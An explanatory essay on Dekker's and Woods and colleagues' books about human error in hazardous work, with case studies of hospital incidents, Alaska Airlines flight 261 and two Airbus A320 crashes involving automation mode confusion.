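# "Ten Questions About Human Error" and "Behind Human Error": how Dekker, Woods and Cook explain accidents

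## The two books and the view of error they oppose

*Ten Questions About Human Error* (2005) and *Behind Human Error* (second edition, 2010) are about why accidents happen in hazardous work, such as flying airliners, giving anaesthetics or running a nuclear plant. Sidney Dekker wrote the first, and David Woods, Dekker, Richard Cook, Leila Johannesen and Nadine Sarter wrote the second. Both books belong to human factors, the study of how people perform with the tools, tasks and organisations around them. They argue that "human error" is a judgment people make after an accident, and that this judgment does not explain the accident.

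### Authors and editions

*Behind Human Error* is the older of the two books, although its second edition came out after *Ten Questions About Human Error*. It began as a report for the US military, published in December 1994 by the Crew System Ergonomics Information Analysis Center, a Department of Defense centre at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Woods, Johannesen, Cook and Sarter, all from one laboratory at Ohio State University, wrote the first edition. Woods had by then spent 15 years observing people at work in cockpits and control rooms. Cook was a practising anaesthetist who had earlier designed operating-room monitors as an engineer. Sarter studied how pilots keep track of cockpit automation, and Johannesen studied how people and computers handle faults in space systems.

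Dekker took a doctorate in the same subject at the same university, but wrote none of the 1994 text. He later became a professor at Lund in Sweden and then at Griffith University in Australia, and flew the Boeing 737 part-time for an airline. In *Ten Questions* he set out to show where the vocabulary and models of human factors hold back progress. The 1994 report had become hard to obtain, and according to the second edition's acknowledgments, requests for an updated version were growing. Ashgate published that version in 2010, with Dekker as second author and sixteen chapters instead of six. James Reason, the British psychologist whose accident model is used throughout the book, commented for the second edition's publisher that many of its ideas "have been aired before in relative isolation". He thought they gained power from being linked, which seems fair, since the book is mostly a synthesis.

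The first edition is now free to read in full, and anything dated 1994 below comes from that edition and its four authors. The opening chapter of the 2010 edition repeats the 1994 introduction almost word for word. Other parts changed a good deal, so a given 1994 passage may not appear in the later book.

CRC Press published Dekker's *Safety Differently* in 2014 as the second edition of *Ten Questions* and describes it as a complete update. Chapters with names like "People as a Problem to Control" replaced the ones titled as questions, and Dekker now presented the human factor as a solution to harness. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) still object to the habit of treating people as components of a work system.

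### The old view

The case for blaming people starts from statistics. Three teams that surveyed anaesthetic incidents between 1984 and 1992 attributed 70 to 75% of them to the human element, and Boeing in 1993 attributed over 70% of aviation incidents to crews. Woods and colleagues cited these figures in 1994 and again in 2010. The argument is that if the equipment mostly works and the people running it fail in seven out of ten incidents, changing the people or giving them less to do should improve safety the most. Employers can train staff longer, write stricter procedures, enforce compliance, dismiss careless workers and automate tasks. These measures seem reasonable at first, and most hazardous industries use all of them to some extent.

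Some people also argue that workers should be held responsible for their errors. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker quotes an *Aviation Week* editor on ValuJet flight 592, which caught fire and crashed after take-off from Miami, killing 110 people. Employees of a maintenance contractor had loaded oxygen generators into the hold without their shipping caps. The editor supported prosecuting them, arguing that people should have some fear of doing such work badly. Dekker replies that the mechanics had no caps to fit, because there were none in Miami, and that frightened employees stop bringing bad news to their bosses. He also calls punishment and learning mutually exclusive, which is a stronger claim than his evidence supports, since he does not compare organisations that punish with organisations that do not.

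According to Woods and colleagues, attributing an accident to human error in this sense means claiming that somebody's performance just before the accident was unambiguously flawed and that it led directly to the outcome. Yet people usually make this judgement only after something has gone wrong, when hindsight has already biased their view of the evidence.

Dekker, Woods and Cook dispute the meaning of the 70% figure more than its arithmetic. People design, maintain, manage and operate every one of these systems, so an investigator who looks for a human failure after an accident will find one. They also take a point from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, that incident reports record only the errors nobody caught in time. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how often people err, or how often they rescue a system that was going wrong.

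### The new view

Dekker calls the position above the "old view" and its rival the "new view", labels he credits to Cook, Woods, Reason and others. In the new view, human error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system and is systematically connected to people's tools, tasks and surroundings. This view also holds that people have to create safety while pursuing several conflicting goals, because systems are not inherently safe.

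Dekker traces the idea to 1947, when Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones studied "pilot errors" in Second World War aircraft. Pilots kept confusing the flap handle with the landing-gear handle, which looked and felt the same and sat next to it. Redesigning the handles could therefore address the error in a way that disciplining pilots could not. Dekker, Siegenthaler and Laursen (2007) give the practical reason for this approach. If an action made sense to the person who took it, it may make sense to the next person too, so replacing the first person does not remove the danger.

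Woods and colleagues opened the 1994 report with a parable about this dispute. A man operates a system that requires him to enter one number when a screen flashes A and another when it flashes B. One day he enters the A number at the B signal, and the machine blows up instead of shutting down. Many people conclude that the operator erred and that there is nothing more to learn. They say he should have checked himself, had better training, or never had the job. Then some "reputedly enlightened" people arrive and blame the managers and designers for creating poor conditions for entering numbers. The managers protest that they entered no numbers, and the designers followed the rules of their profession. Nobody knew what the consequences would be, and everyone had deadlines and budgets. A small voice in the crowd reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight. When the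 managers ask what to do differently, and how anyone can know that the proposed fixes are worth the fortunes they cost, the enlightened people hesitate. The story ends in a confusion of languages.

The joke largely supports Dekker, Woods and Cook. Moving the blame from the operator to the manager repeats the old judgment one level up. Dekker makes this complaint about the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to sort the causes of accidents. Its users can record that a supervisor "failed to provide oversight", which he regards as a verdict on the supervisor that leaves the supervisor's conduct unexplained. The managers' question about cost is reasonable and harder to deal with, and nothing in the new view by itself answers it.

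### The premises

The 1994 report has a chapter of fourteen premises. The second edition lists fifteen, the first of which is that "human error" is an attribution made after the fact. The authors' case studies rely mostly on a few of these premises.

*Error is where an investigation starts.* Suppose operators repeatedly confuse two switches. "They confused the switches" describes the event but doesn't explain it. Woods and colleagues want the investigator to ask what caused the confusion, such as a memory lapse, a missing cue, or a device on which the same switch does different things at different times. They use Erik Hollnagel's distinction between the phenotype of an error (its outward appearance) and its genotype (the mechanism underneath). Two errors that look the same may need different remedies because their mechanisms differ.

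An outcome does not reliably show how well the work was done. A physician may assess and treat an injured patient correctly and still lose the patient because the injuries were too severe. A pilot may set the automation wrongly, notice an odd reading and recover. The authors therefore separate outcome failures, such as a death or a lost aircraft, from process defects, which are departures from some standard of how to do the work. They insist that anyone who alleges a process defect state the standard, because otherwise "error" may mean only that the result was bad.

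*Accidents need several contributors, each necessary but sufficient only together.* Hazardous industries protect themselves against single failures with backups, alarms and procedures, so the accidents that still occur tend to result from several failures combined. If an accident needed conditions A, B and C, removing any one would have prevented it, and any one or two could have been present for years without harm. Nothing in the combination makes one condition the real cause. Dekker compares the causal network to cracks spreading in a window, where the investigator alone decides when to stop tracing them.

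In the second edition of *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Dekker and colleagues write that what people label human error is "never the cause of an accident". Their premise supports a weaker claim. If every contributor is necessary and the operator's action is one of them, then that action is as much a cause as the rest, but investigators can't single it out as the cause and stop there.

*The same factors produce expertise and error.* Rasmussen liked to quote the physicist Ernst Mach's remark that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental source". Experts rely on simplified models and practised routines in complicated work because nobody can consider everything in the time available. A simplification that lets an anaesthetist act quickly in most cases will mislead in the case it leaves out. Managers therefore cannot eliminate the errors without losing some of the skill, because rules strict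 enough to prevent every bad improvisation will also prevent some good ones. How much is lost presumably depends on the work, and it might be very little in a job with few surprises.

### Sharp end, blunt end and local rationality

Dekker, Woods and Cook use "practitioner" for a person who does the hazardous work, such as a pilot, an anaesthetist or a control-room operator. Practitioners are at the *sharp end* of the system, where they act directly on the hazardous process. Managers, designers, regulators and suppliers are at the *blunt end*, and they set the resources and constraints of the sharp end. For example, a hospital administrator doesn't treat patients but influences how many operations the anaesthetist has to fit into a day. Reason introduced this image in 1990.

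So is the latent failure model. A *latent failure* is a weakness already in the system that does harm only when another event triggers it. Reason compares latent failures to pathogens resident in a body and contrasts them with active failures, the unsafe acts at the sharp end whose effects appear almost at once. Before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a maintenance problem had left the nuclear plant's emergency feedwater system unavailable, which did no damage until the operators needed that water. In the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the latent failure was a vulnerable seal in the booster rocket, and the trigger was a decision to launch in cold weather. Woods and colleagues concede in a footnote that "failure" is a loose word for conditions that can lead to a failure. Reason thought that finding and correcting these conditions in advance offered the best chance of reducing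 accidents. Woods and colleagues admit that this is very hard, because the system appears to work until the trigger comes.

*Local rationality* is the principle that people act sensibly given their knowledge, attention and goals at the time. It comes from the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "bounded rationality", which holds that human minds have limited capacity compared with the problems they face, so people settle for good-enough methods. Woods and colleagues add that locally rational behaviour can still be wrong. The investigator's task is to reconstruct what the practitioner knew, was attending to and wanted, and to find the point at which the problem demanded more than those resources could provide.

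This is a working assumption more than a finding, because an investigator who assumes that an action made sense will look for the reasons and usually find some. It also takes people's goals as given. The aviation writer Tony Kern describes "rogue pilots" who put their own egos above everyone's safety, and the assumption doesn't fit them well. Dekker treats Kern's account as an example of what he calls the Bad Apple Theory, the belief that a safe system only needs to get rid of its bad members. But even if Dekker is right that such pilots explain few accidents, it doesn't follow that there are none.

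### Ten questions, five parts

Dekker built the 2005 book around questions that people ask after accidents, in training rooms and in management meetings. Six of the ten questions are about explanation.

| Dekker's question | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. Was it mechanical failure or human error? | Explanation: whether the two come apart |
| 2. Why do safe systems fail? | Explanation: slow drift towards an accident |
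| 3. Why are doctors more dangerous than gun owners? | Explanation: the value of error counts |
| 4. Don't errors exist? | Explanation: error as fact or as judgment |
| 5. If you lose situation awareness, what replaces it? | Explanation: a newer name for error |
| 6. Why do operators become complacent? | Explanation: another such name |
| 7. Why don't they follow the procedures? | Procedures |
| 8. Can we automate human error out of the system? | Automation |
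| 9. Will the system be safe? | Prediction |
| 10. Should we hold people accountable? | Accountability |

In the third question, *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, Dekker (2006) jokingly compares the two groups. Dividing the estimated deaths from medical error by the roughly 700,000 physicians in the United States can make doctors look deadlier than people who own guns. He uses the comparison to argue against error counting in general, which he attributes to a naive belief that errors are objects that can be counted. He grants that a count is attractive because it immediately gives managers a number they can use to compare hospitals or airlines. Questions 5 and 6 are about vocabulary. "Situation awareness" means a person's grasp of what is going on around them. In Dekker's view, an investigator who writes that a pilot lost situation awareness has only recorded that the pilot missed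 something everyone now knows mattered.

The 2010 edition of "Behind Human Error" has five parts. The first sets out the premises, and the second covers models of how complex systems fail, from Reason's to more recent work on resilience. The third is about how practitioners at the sharp end use knowledge, shift attention and handle conflicting goals. The fourth covers clumsy technology, including mode error, in which someone takes an action that is right for one mode of a device while the device is in another. The fifth covers hindsight, learning and accountability after an accident.

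## Two hospital incidents and Alaska Airlines 261: how expertise fails and what the blunt end contributes

Woods and colleagues name three factors that govern both the skilled and the mistaken decisions of practitioners at the sharp end. *Knowledge* includes what people know about the system and whether they recall it at the right moment. *Attention* is how they divide their focus when several things are changing at once. *Strategic factors* are the trade-offs they make between conflicting goals, usually with too little time or information.

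These factors apply to teams and their equipment as well as to individuals. Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, who studied British air traffic control, saw equipment fail regularly over several months. They concluded that the system's reliability came from how controllers, chiefs and assistants worked together, and that no single person, rule or machine could account for it.

### The heart attack

An elderly patient came to an emergency room with a painful, blue arm that had no pulse, because a clot was blocking an artery. The patient had diabetes, high blood pressure, a previous heart attack, an earlier bypass operation and worsening heart failure. Physicians gave insulin and the diuretic furosemide, which makes the kidneys pass more water. A surgeon then removed the clot under local anaesthetic, while an anaesthetist sedated the patient and dealt with the other medical problems.

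The patient's blood carried too little oxygen, and the anaesthetist tried one method after another until saturation rose from 88% to the high 90s. Blood pressure was 210/120 and stayed close to that on a nitroglycerine drip. The anaesthetist added nifedipine, another drug that lowers blood pressure, and within ten minutes the upper figure had fallen to 90, much further than he intended. He cut back the nitroglycerine, and it rose to 140. The patient survived, but later blood tests showed a heart attack around the time of the emergency treatment and surgery.

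The anaesthetist apparently believed that the patient's blood volume was high, as it usually is in heart failure, when it was actually low. The patient's blood glucose was 800, several times the normal level. Kidneys can't reabsorb that much sugar, so some of it leaves in the urine and takes water with it. Furosemide was removing more water. The low volume probably explains why the pressure dropped so far once the drugs had relaxed the blood vessels, and it probably also strained a heart that was already short of oxygen. The emergency room physicians had missed the problem before the anaesthetist did.

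Senior colleagues told the anaesthetist that he had been "responding from the gut to each little bit of stuff". Woods and colleagues consider three explanations for this.

The anaesthetist may have had a faulty mental model, meaning a wrong or incomplete picture of how glucose, urine and blood volume affect each other. This is plausible because he did not routinely work in cardiovascular anaesthesia. But he could explain the relationships after the incident, which suggests *inert knowledge*, knowledge a person has but does not call to mind when it would help. The usual cues for this mechanism were absent, and the low oxygen was also taking up his attention. Sarter and Woods found something similar in pilots who could recite facts about their automation in a debriefing but had failed to use them in flight. The anaesthetist's explanation does not prove that he knew the mechanism beforehand,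 though, because he may have worked it out only after the result pointed to it.

The remaining explanation is oversimplification. Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson found that some medical students, and even some practising physicians, misunderstood complex processes by treating connected things as separate or changing things as static. The anaesthetist's conduct fits this, since he treated oxygen and blood pressure as separate problems. The rule that heart failure means too much fluid is also a simplification, which works for most patients but failed for this one. Payne, Bettman and Johnson showed that when time is short, such shortcuts can produce more correct choices than thorough methods.

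Woods and colleagues could not tell which explanation applied, or whether several did. They would have needed to know more about this anaesthetist's training and about what other anaesthetists know, and investigators rarely collect such data. They add in a footnote that the patient might have had the heart attack no matter what anyone did.

The uncertainty matters because each explanation calls for a different remedy. A lecture on glucose and blood volume could correct a faulty model but might do little for inert knowledge, which people need to practise using in realistic cases. Oversimplification calls for teaching people where a shortcut stops working, or for bringing in a specialist. A hospital could not choose a remedy from the label "human error" or from this analysis, so the three explanations are probably more useful as questions for an investigator than as a diagnosis.

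### Fixation

The anaesthetist's colleagues complained that he moved between problems without forming a whole picture. People can also hold on to a picture for too long. *Fixation* is the failure to revise an assessment of a situation despite opportunities to do so. The initial assessment is usually reasonable given the early evidence, but the person then misses, discounts or explains away what comes later. Woods and colleagues think the operating teams at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did this. De Keyser and Woods described three patterns in 1990:

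- "Everything but that": people consider many hypotheses but never the correct one. They jump from one action to another without success, so their behaviour looks incoherent.
- "This and nothing else": people stick to one strategy or goal. They may repeat an action or recheck the same reading several times, notice that nothing has improved, and carry on.
- "Everything is O.K.": people do not react to signs of trouble, even when there are several, because they don't take the signs at face value.

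Some problems make fixation more likely. In what Johnson and colleagues call garden-path problems, strong early cues suggest a plausible wrong answer, and weaker cues for the right one arrive later. A method that usually works will then mislead a competent person. Discounting a warning is not always wrong, because false alarms are common in many control rooms and operating theatres. Someone who follows up every signal may never form a coherent picture, which was roughly the complaint about the anaesthetist.

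This makes fixation hard to identify fairly, because an investigator has to say which cue should have changed the person's mind, and that is much easier after learning the answer. Woods and colleagues report that a team usually needs somebody with a fresh view to break out of a fixation, so an organisation can bring in a newcomer or have some members assess the situation separately. It also helps to know when to stop looking for the cause. In simulated emergencies run by Schwid and O'Donnell, about a third of the physicians undertreated dangerously low blood pressure while they searched for its source. But a team whose drug pump had malfunctioned treated the falling pressure successfully before they found the reason for it.

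### The busy weekend

One weekend at a large city hospital, four anaesthetists were on duty, three of them still in training. Five operations were waiting, all too urgent for the regular schedule. Four were in the main building: an in vitro fertilisation, a perforated abdominal organ, an artery reconstruction in a leg and an appendectomy. The fifth, in another building, was an exploratory abdominal operation. The main operating suite had enough nurses and technicians to run only two rooms at once. Surgeons complained that their cases were becoming more urgent. A nurse demanded that the exploratory operation go first, since the staff assigned to it could not go home until it was over. The anaesthetist in charge was under pressure to start some cases while others were finishing.

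The hospital was also a major trauma centre and had to be able to start a large emergency operation within ten minutes, so the general rule was to keep an anaesthetist free. The anaesthetist in charge assigned everyone, including herself, to the waiting cases, and for about an hour nobody was available for a trauma patient. None arrived, and the team completed all the operations.

She had sensible reasons. Nobody had reported a trauma patient on the way, and most trauma came in the late evening or early morning. Finishing the waiting cases would free the team before then. Trauma that needed immediate surgery reached this hospital once or twice a week, or about a 1% chance in any given hour, and presumably less at that time of day. Delaying the waiting patients would probably have done less harm than leaving a trauma patient without an anaesthetist, but the delay was certain. Woods and colleagues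 point out that the safest anaesthetic is the one nobody gives, in answer to administrators who might say that safety should come first. Both of her options put some patient at risk, so that principle could not have helped her choose.

She could choose the order of the operations, but not how many people worked that weekend or whether a hospital with four anaesthetists on duty should also take trauma cases. Because of staffing decisions made at the blunt end, she had to decide whose operation to delay. Many of the staff considered this a typical weekend, so the hospital was routinely relying on whoever was in charge to make up the difference between what it had promised and what its staff could do. That doesn't prove the staffing was wrong. Woods and colleagues do not estimate what an extra anaesthetist would cost, and a hospital staffed for every possible peak would have people idle much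 of the time.

They use the term *responsibility-authority double bind* for situations in which practitioners answer for an outcome but lack the authority to do what they think necessary. The anaesthetist was partly in this position. A nuclear plant that Hirschhorn studied is a clearer case. After Three Mile Island, the plant's managers required staff to follow every written procedure exactly, but the procedures had gaps and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from a procedure or if they followed one that turned out to be inadequate. Officially changing a procedure was slow. One worker said they coped by "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

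Even the layout of an airport can create such a dilemma. If crews de-ice their aircraft before joining the take-off queue, the fluid loses its effect while they wait, and they lose their place if they go back for more. Each crew must decide how long a wait is too long. The airport could ease the problem by moving the de-icing nearer the runway.

### Alaska Airlines 261

The anaesthetist knew that she was short of people, but Dekker's 2005 example of the blunt end, Alaska Airlines flight 261, involves decisions whose effects stayed hidden for years. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000. All 88 people on board died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

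Pilots trim this type of aircraft by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A motor turns a long screw, the jackscrew, inside a nut whose threads hold the stabiliser in position. The nut is made of softer metal, so it wears first. On flight 261, about 90% of the nut's thread had worn away before the rest sheared off. Two maintenance tasks should have prevented this: greasing the jackscrew, and an "end play check" that measures the gap between screw and nut to show how far the nut has worn. The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) gives Alaska's intervals for both. The "A", "B" and "C" checks in the table are sets of maintenance tasks, and C is the most extensive.

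| Year | Greasing interval (flight hours) | How Alaska arrived at it | Wear check interval (flight hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | Every second B check | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | Every B check, now less frequent | |
| 1988 | 1,000 | No more B checks; every eighth A check | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | Longer gap between A checks | |
| 1994 | 1,600 | Longer gap between A checks | |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | Separate task, every eight months | about 9,550 |
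| 2000, after the crash | 650 | Order from the regulator | 2,000 |

Most of these steps look unremarkable. In 1991 and 1994 Alaska spaced out its A checks but still greased at every eighth one, so the greasing interval grew as a by-product. A review board chaired by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had set greasing at 3,600 flight hours or 15 months. Alaska's new interval in 1996 was well within that limit, and the FAA inspector for the airline accepted it on this basis. But the board had extended a whole package of tasks without analysing each one. It did not consider the manufacturer's earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the change.

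The wear check has a similar history. In 1996, to justify longer gaps between C checks, Alaska reviewed the faults recorded on five aircraft from its fleet of just over 40. After the review, the airline kept two other lubrication tasks on shorter intervals, but it did not consider the wear check separately. The FAA approved the extension about a month later.

Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, argues that each extension made sense to the people who approved it, and that nobody broke a rule. This is a little generous, because the manufacturer's guidance was to check for wear every 7,200 flight hours or 30 months, *whichever came first*. Alaska kept the 30 months and dropped the hours, and its aircraft flew so much that the interval was about a third longer than the guidance allowed. The manufacturer had also written to airlines in 1984 and 1991 to repeat its advice to grease the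 jackscrew every 600 hours. The NTSB confirmed that Alaska's maintenance department received the 1991 letter.

Dekker also makes the growth of the interval look longer and smoother than it was. He starts from the 300 to 350 hours in the manufacturer's documents of the 1960s, which makes the final interval almost ten times the original. Alaska started at 700 hours, so its interval grew less than fourfold. Dekker gives 1,000 hours for 1987, when Alaska had shortened the interval to 500.

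In September 1997, mechanics checking for wear measured a gap of 0.040 inch, exactly the permitted maximum, and an inspector wrote an instruction to replace the part. A lead mechanic on a later shift crossed it out, because 0.040 was within limits, and ordered a recheck. The recheck gave 0.033 inch five times in a row, and the aircraft went back into service. The next check was not due until spring 2000. At the expected rate of wear, 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours, the nut would have been far from failure by then, but it wore about twelve times as fast.

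The NTSB blamed insufficient lubrication for the wear and listed the longer intervals, and the FAA's approval of them, as contributing factors. Investigators found no usable grease on the working part of the screw. The mechanic who last greased it thought the job took about an hour, but the manufacturer allowed four and a half. The long interval made a bad greasing more dangerous because the next chance to correct it was eight months away.

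### Drift and latent failure

Dekker calls this process *drift into failure*, in which normal operations slowly move towards the edge of what is safe. He accepts that the 2,550-hour interval was a latent failure, in Reason's terms, but objects that this description identifies the weakness without explaining how the weakness developed.

He argues that this happens because organisations get much better feedback about efficiency than about safety. An airline that greases its jackscrews less often can measure the savings immediately, but it can't measure the loss of safety while the jackscrews keep working. Each time it lengthens the interval between greasings without an accident, the next extension seems justified. Incident reports are unlikely to reveal the problem, because people report departures from normal practice and the practice itself has changed. Mechanics at Alaska had little reason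 to report that they greased the jackscrew at night from the basket of a lift truck, reaching through small panels they could hardly see into, because they worked in those conditions all the time.

Dekker wants accident models that describe this process, and he points to Nancy Leveson's work on control. In her approach, each level of a system limits what the level below may do, and accidents happen when those limits gradually loosen. Managers and regulators need accurate feedback to set the limits properly, but years without jackscrew failures misled them.

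Drift is probably less distinct from latent failure than Dekker suggests, since it can simply be the way a latent failure grows. *Alaska Airlines Flight 261*, a paper that applies Reason's model to the same crash, also describes economic and organisational effects that accumulated. It concludes that the organisation gave safety minimal importance, whereas Dekker sees normal people doing normal work. The two accounts seem to differ more over how to judge the managers than over what happened.

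Drift is also hard to recognise before an accident. US Airways greased its jackscrews every 2,500 hours, nearly the same interval as Alaska. Yet inspections after the crash found no reportable problems in its 62 aircraft of this type, against six in Alaska's 34, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). The interval alone can't explain the wear. Dekker writes that all open systems are continually adrift. If so, drift doesn't distinguish an airline heading for an accident from one saving money safely. He wants organisations to monitor how they adapt to commercial pressure, but he offers no measure that Alaska could have used to decide which extension to refuse. A less ambitious rule, requiring a separate review of each safety-critical task before extending its interval, might have helped more.

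### "Management error"

A manager may feel that this argument only shifts the blame from front-line workers to the people above them. The NTSB did place some of the blame higher up. It found that the FAA had repeatedly let Alaska extend the intervals without good reason, and its acting chairwoman said the agency had "failed miserably", according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002).

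Woods and colleagues reply that "management error", like operator error, is only where an investigation starts. Managers, designers and regulators are also practitioners with a sharp end of their own, where they work with limited knowledge, divided attention and conflicting goals, under constraints that others set. A designer, for example, may not know how a device affects its users, or may run out of time and leave the difficulties to the users' trainers. The same analysis fits the FAA inspector who accepted Alaska's greasing interval. Official guidance allowed an even longer interval, and the NTSB discusses a memorandum about staff shortages in the FAA office that oversaw Alaska.

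The reply is consistent, but it gives an investigator no natural place to stop. Whoever decided how many inspectors the FAA could afford also had a budget. Woods and colleagues suggest a practical answer when they say that research on error should aim to produce changes that increase safety. An investigator could then stop on reaching something that somebody can change. This rule is too weak by itself, because the easiest thing for an airline to change is its mechanics, and stopping there would be a return to the old view.

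It works better with the further condition that the change should still protect people when someone else is doing the job, since the new view holds that replacing a person does not remove the danger. Dismissing the lead mechanic who crossed out the replacement order would not meet this condition. The 650-hour greasing limit meets it, at least in part, because a bad greasing no longer has to last eight months. But the limit still relies on mechanics to grease properly, and Dekker complains that the NTSB fell back on maintenance after showing at length how maintenance had failed. A tail that stayed controllable after the nut failed would be a better answer, although the NTSB accepted that designers cannot always provide one.

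## A drug pump and two Airbus crashes: automation surprises

Designers at the blunt end affect practitioners most directly through computerised equipment, because its design determines what people can see of the machine and what each button does. An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its users did not expect and cannot readily explain. Woods and colleagues give examples from an operating theatre and airliners in their 1994 report.

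### The drug pump

During a coronary bypass operation, the patient's systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) rose above 160. The physicians started an infusion of sodium nitroprusside, a potent drug that lowers blood pressure. An infusion controller, one of five set up for the operation, regulated the flow by detecting drops falling through a chamber in the line.

Somebody had assembled this controller in a way that let the drug run freely, but nobody could tell at first because a valve further down the line was closed. The controller detected no drops and sounded an alarm, so a physician checked the tubing, opened the valve and restarted the device. The drug then ran in a continuous stream with no separate drops, so the controller again registered no flow and gave the same alarm message. The message had been correct the first time, but now the patient was getting far too much of the drug.

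The blood pressure was already falling. The physicians concluded that the patient no longer needed nitroprusside and pressed the button marked "off". This cut the power to the controller but left the line open, and the systolic pressure dropped below 60.

When they looked for the cause, they had good reason to rule out the pump, because they had turned it off and its alarms had indicated that no drug was flowing. Other evidence was hard to see. The sensor hid the drip chamber, an aluminium shield hid the shrinking bag of fluid, and the tubes from five devices were difficult to trace.

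The physicians saved the patient without knowing what was wrong. Extra fluid did not help, so they gave repeated injections of two drugs that raise blood pressure and quickly put the patient on bypass. The injections were ideal against an overdose of nitroprusside, although nobody yet suspected one. The physicians turned their attention to the bags only when they went to hang one for a continuous infusion of the antidote, and by then the nitroprusside bag was nearly empty. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

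These physicians were fairly experienced with the device, so more training is not the obvious remedy. Someone assembled the controller wrongly, and that matters, but a pump that closed the line when switched off would have made the mistake much less dangerous.

### Strasbourg and the number 33

The pump's alarm gave the same message for two opposite conditions. A similar problem arises when the same input has different effects in different modes, which makes mode errors possible. Woods and colleagues think a mode error contributed to the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, which killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

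The A320's autopilot could descend at a set vertical speed, in feet per minute, or a set flight path angle, in degrees. Pilots set both with the same knob, read both in the same window, and switched between the two modes with a button. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", with the name of the active mode nearby. The captain had briefed a descent of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

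To compare the two, assume a ground speed of 145 knots. A knot is one nautical mile (about 6,076 feet) per hour, so the aircraft moves forward about 14,700 feet per minute. Multiplying this by the tangent of the angle gives the rate of descent:

14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 14,700 × 0.0577 ≈ 850 feet per minute

The actual rate was almost four times as high, a descent angle of nearly 13 degrees at this speed. The aircraft had been level at 5,000 feet and hit a mountain at about 2,620 feet. Losing those roughly 2,380 feet takes about 43 seconds at 3,300 feet per minute, compared with nearly three minutes at 850.

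Woods and colleagues write that the crew "apparently" believed the autopilot was in angle mode. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) rates this explanation "quite probable". It gives the same rating to the possibility that the pilots knew they were in vertical-speed mode and dialled 33 because it was the number from the briefing. The Commission thought a fault in the control panel improbable. One A320 panel did corrupt the pilots' settings eight months later, but this was the only such fault known in 1.4 million flight hours.

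The autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode, but the flight recorder data cannot show which mode the pilots thought it was in. The autopilot eases off shortly before it reaches its target rate, and the recording shows this happening at about 2,250 feet per minute. That matches the Commission's simulation of vertical-speed mode with a target of 3,300. In angle mode, even at the steepest setting, the easing would have come at about 1,965.

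In Hollnagel's terms, the two explanations have the same phenotype but different genotypes. A more noticeable mode label would help pilots who had lost track of the mode, but might do little for pilots who knew the mode and carried over the wrong number. Showing the vertical speed in full should help both. Airbus later made this change, and the window now shows "-3300".

The wrong number was also only one cause of the accident. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) lists a late change of approach, a sudden rush of work, a lack of cross-checks between two pilots who barely communicated, and the absence of a ground-proximity warning. Woods and colleagues mention such contributors only in passing. But the Commission also thought the autopilot's design made certain errors more likely under heavy workload, and that better training could not rule out a repeat.

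Woods and colleagues quote the head of safety at British Airways, who reported that one of the airline's crews had earlier confused the same two modes, and that another operator had two similar incidents on record. British Airways instructors had devised their own training to prevent the confusion. This probably protected their pilots, but it left the latent failure in place for everyone else. According to Flight International, French prosecutors later charged Bernard Ziegler, Airbus's former chief engineer, over the design, and he was acquitted.

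### Bangalore and the indirect mode change

An autopilot can also change modes without anyone selecting the new one. Woods and colleagues illustrate this with Indian Airlines flight 605, another A320, which crashed on approach to Bangalore on 14 February 1990, killing 92 of the 146 people on board.

The aircraft had entered a mode called open descent, in which the engines stay at idle and the pilot or autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. This works well for a long descent from high altitude. Near the runway, pilots need the engines to maintain speed while they follow a fixed path. If they try to follow that path in open descent, the aircraft slows down.

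Woods and colleagues count at least five ways to enter open descent. In two, the pilot deliberately selects the mode. The other three are side effects of something else, such as choosing a new target altitude at a particular moment, or a protection against flying too fast. In their account, a pilot selected a lower target altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous one, and changing the target at that point also changed the mode.

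In the official inquiry's *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN*, Bhat (1990) concluded that it was impossible to identify why the mode had engaged. The Indian government thought the most probable reason was a mix-up between two neighbouring knobs. The pilot flying, who was qualifying as a captain, had asked for a descent of 700 feet per minute, and the check pilot supervising him may have dialled an *altitude* of 700 feet. If so, the case resembles the 1947 example of the flap and landing-gear handles. Bhat recommended a similar remedy, a vertical-speed knob that turns up and down like a wheel.

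The FAA's *Airbus A320-231* gives a timeline from the flight recorders. The target speed was 132 knots.

| Seconds before impact | Height above ground (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 512 | 132 to 136 | Aircraft enters open descent |
| 24 | 300 | 125 | Check pilot remarks that they are in open descent |
| 14 | 200 | 118 | Engines still at idle |
| 8 | 135 | 109 | Automatic protection commands full thrust |
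| 7 | about 125 | 106 | Pilot flying says "Hey, we are going down" and pushes the thrust levers forward |

Woods and colleagues write that the crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover. But according to the timeline, the check pilot had named the mode 14 seconds earlier. The engines needed about eight seconds to reach full power, so the pilots could still have saved the aircraft then.

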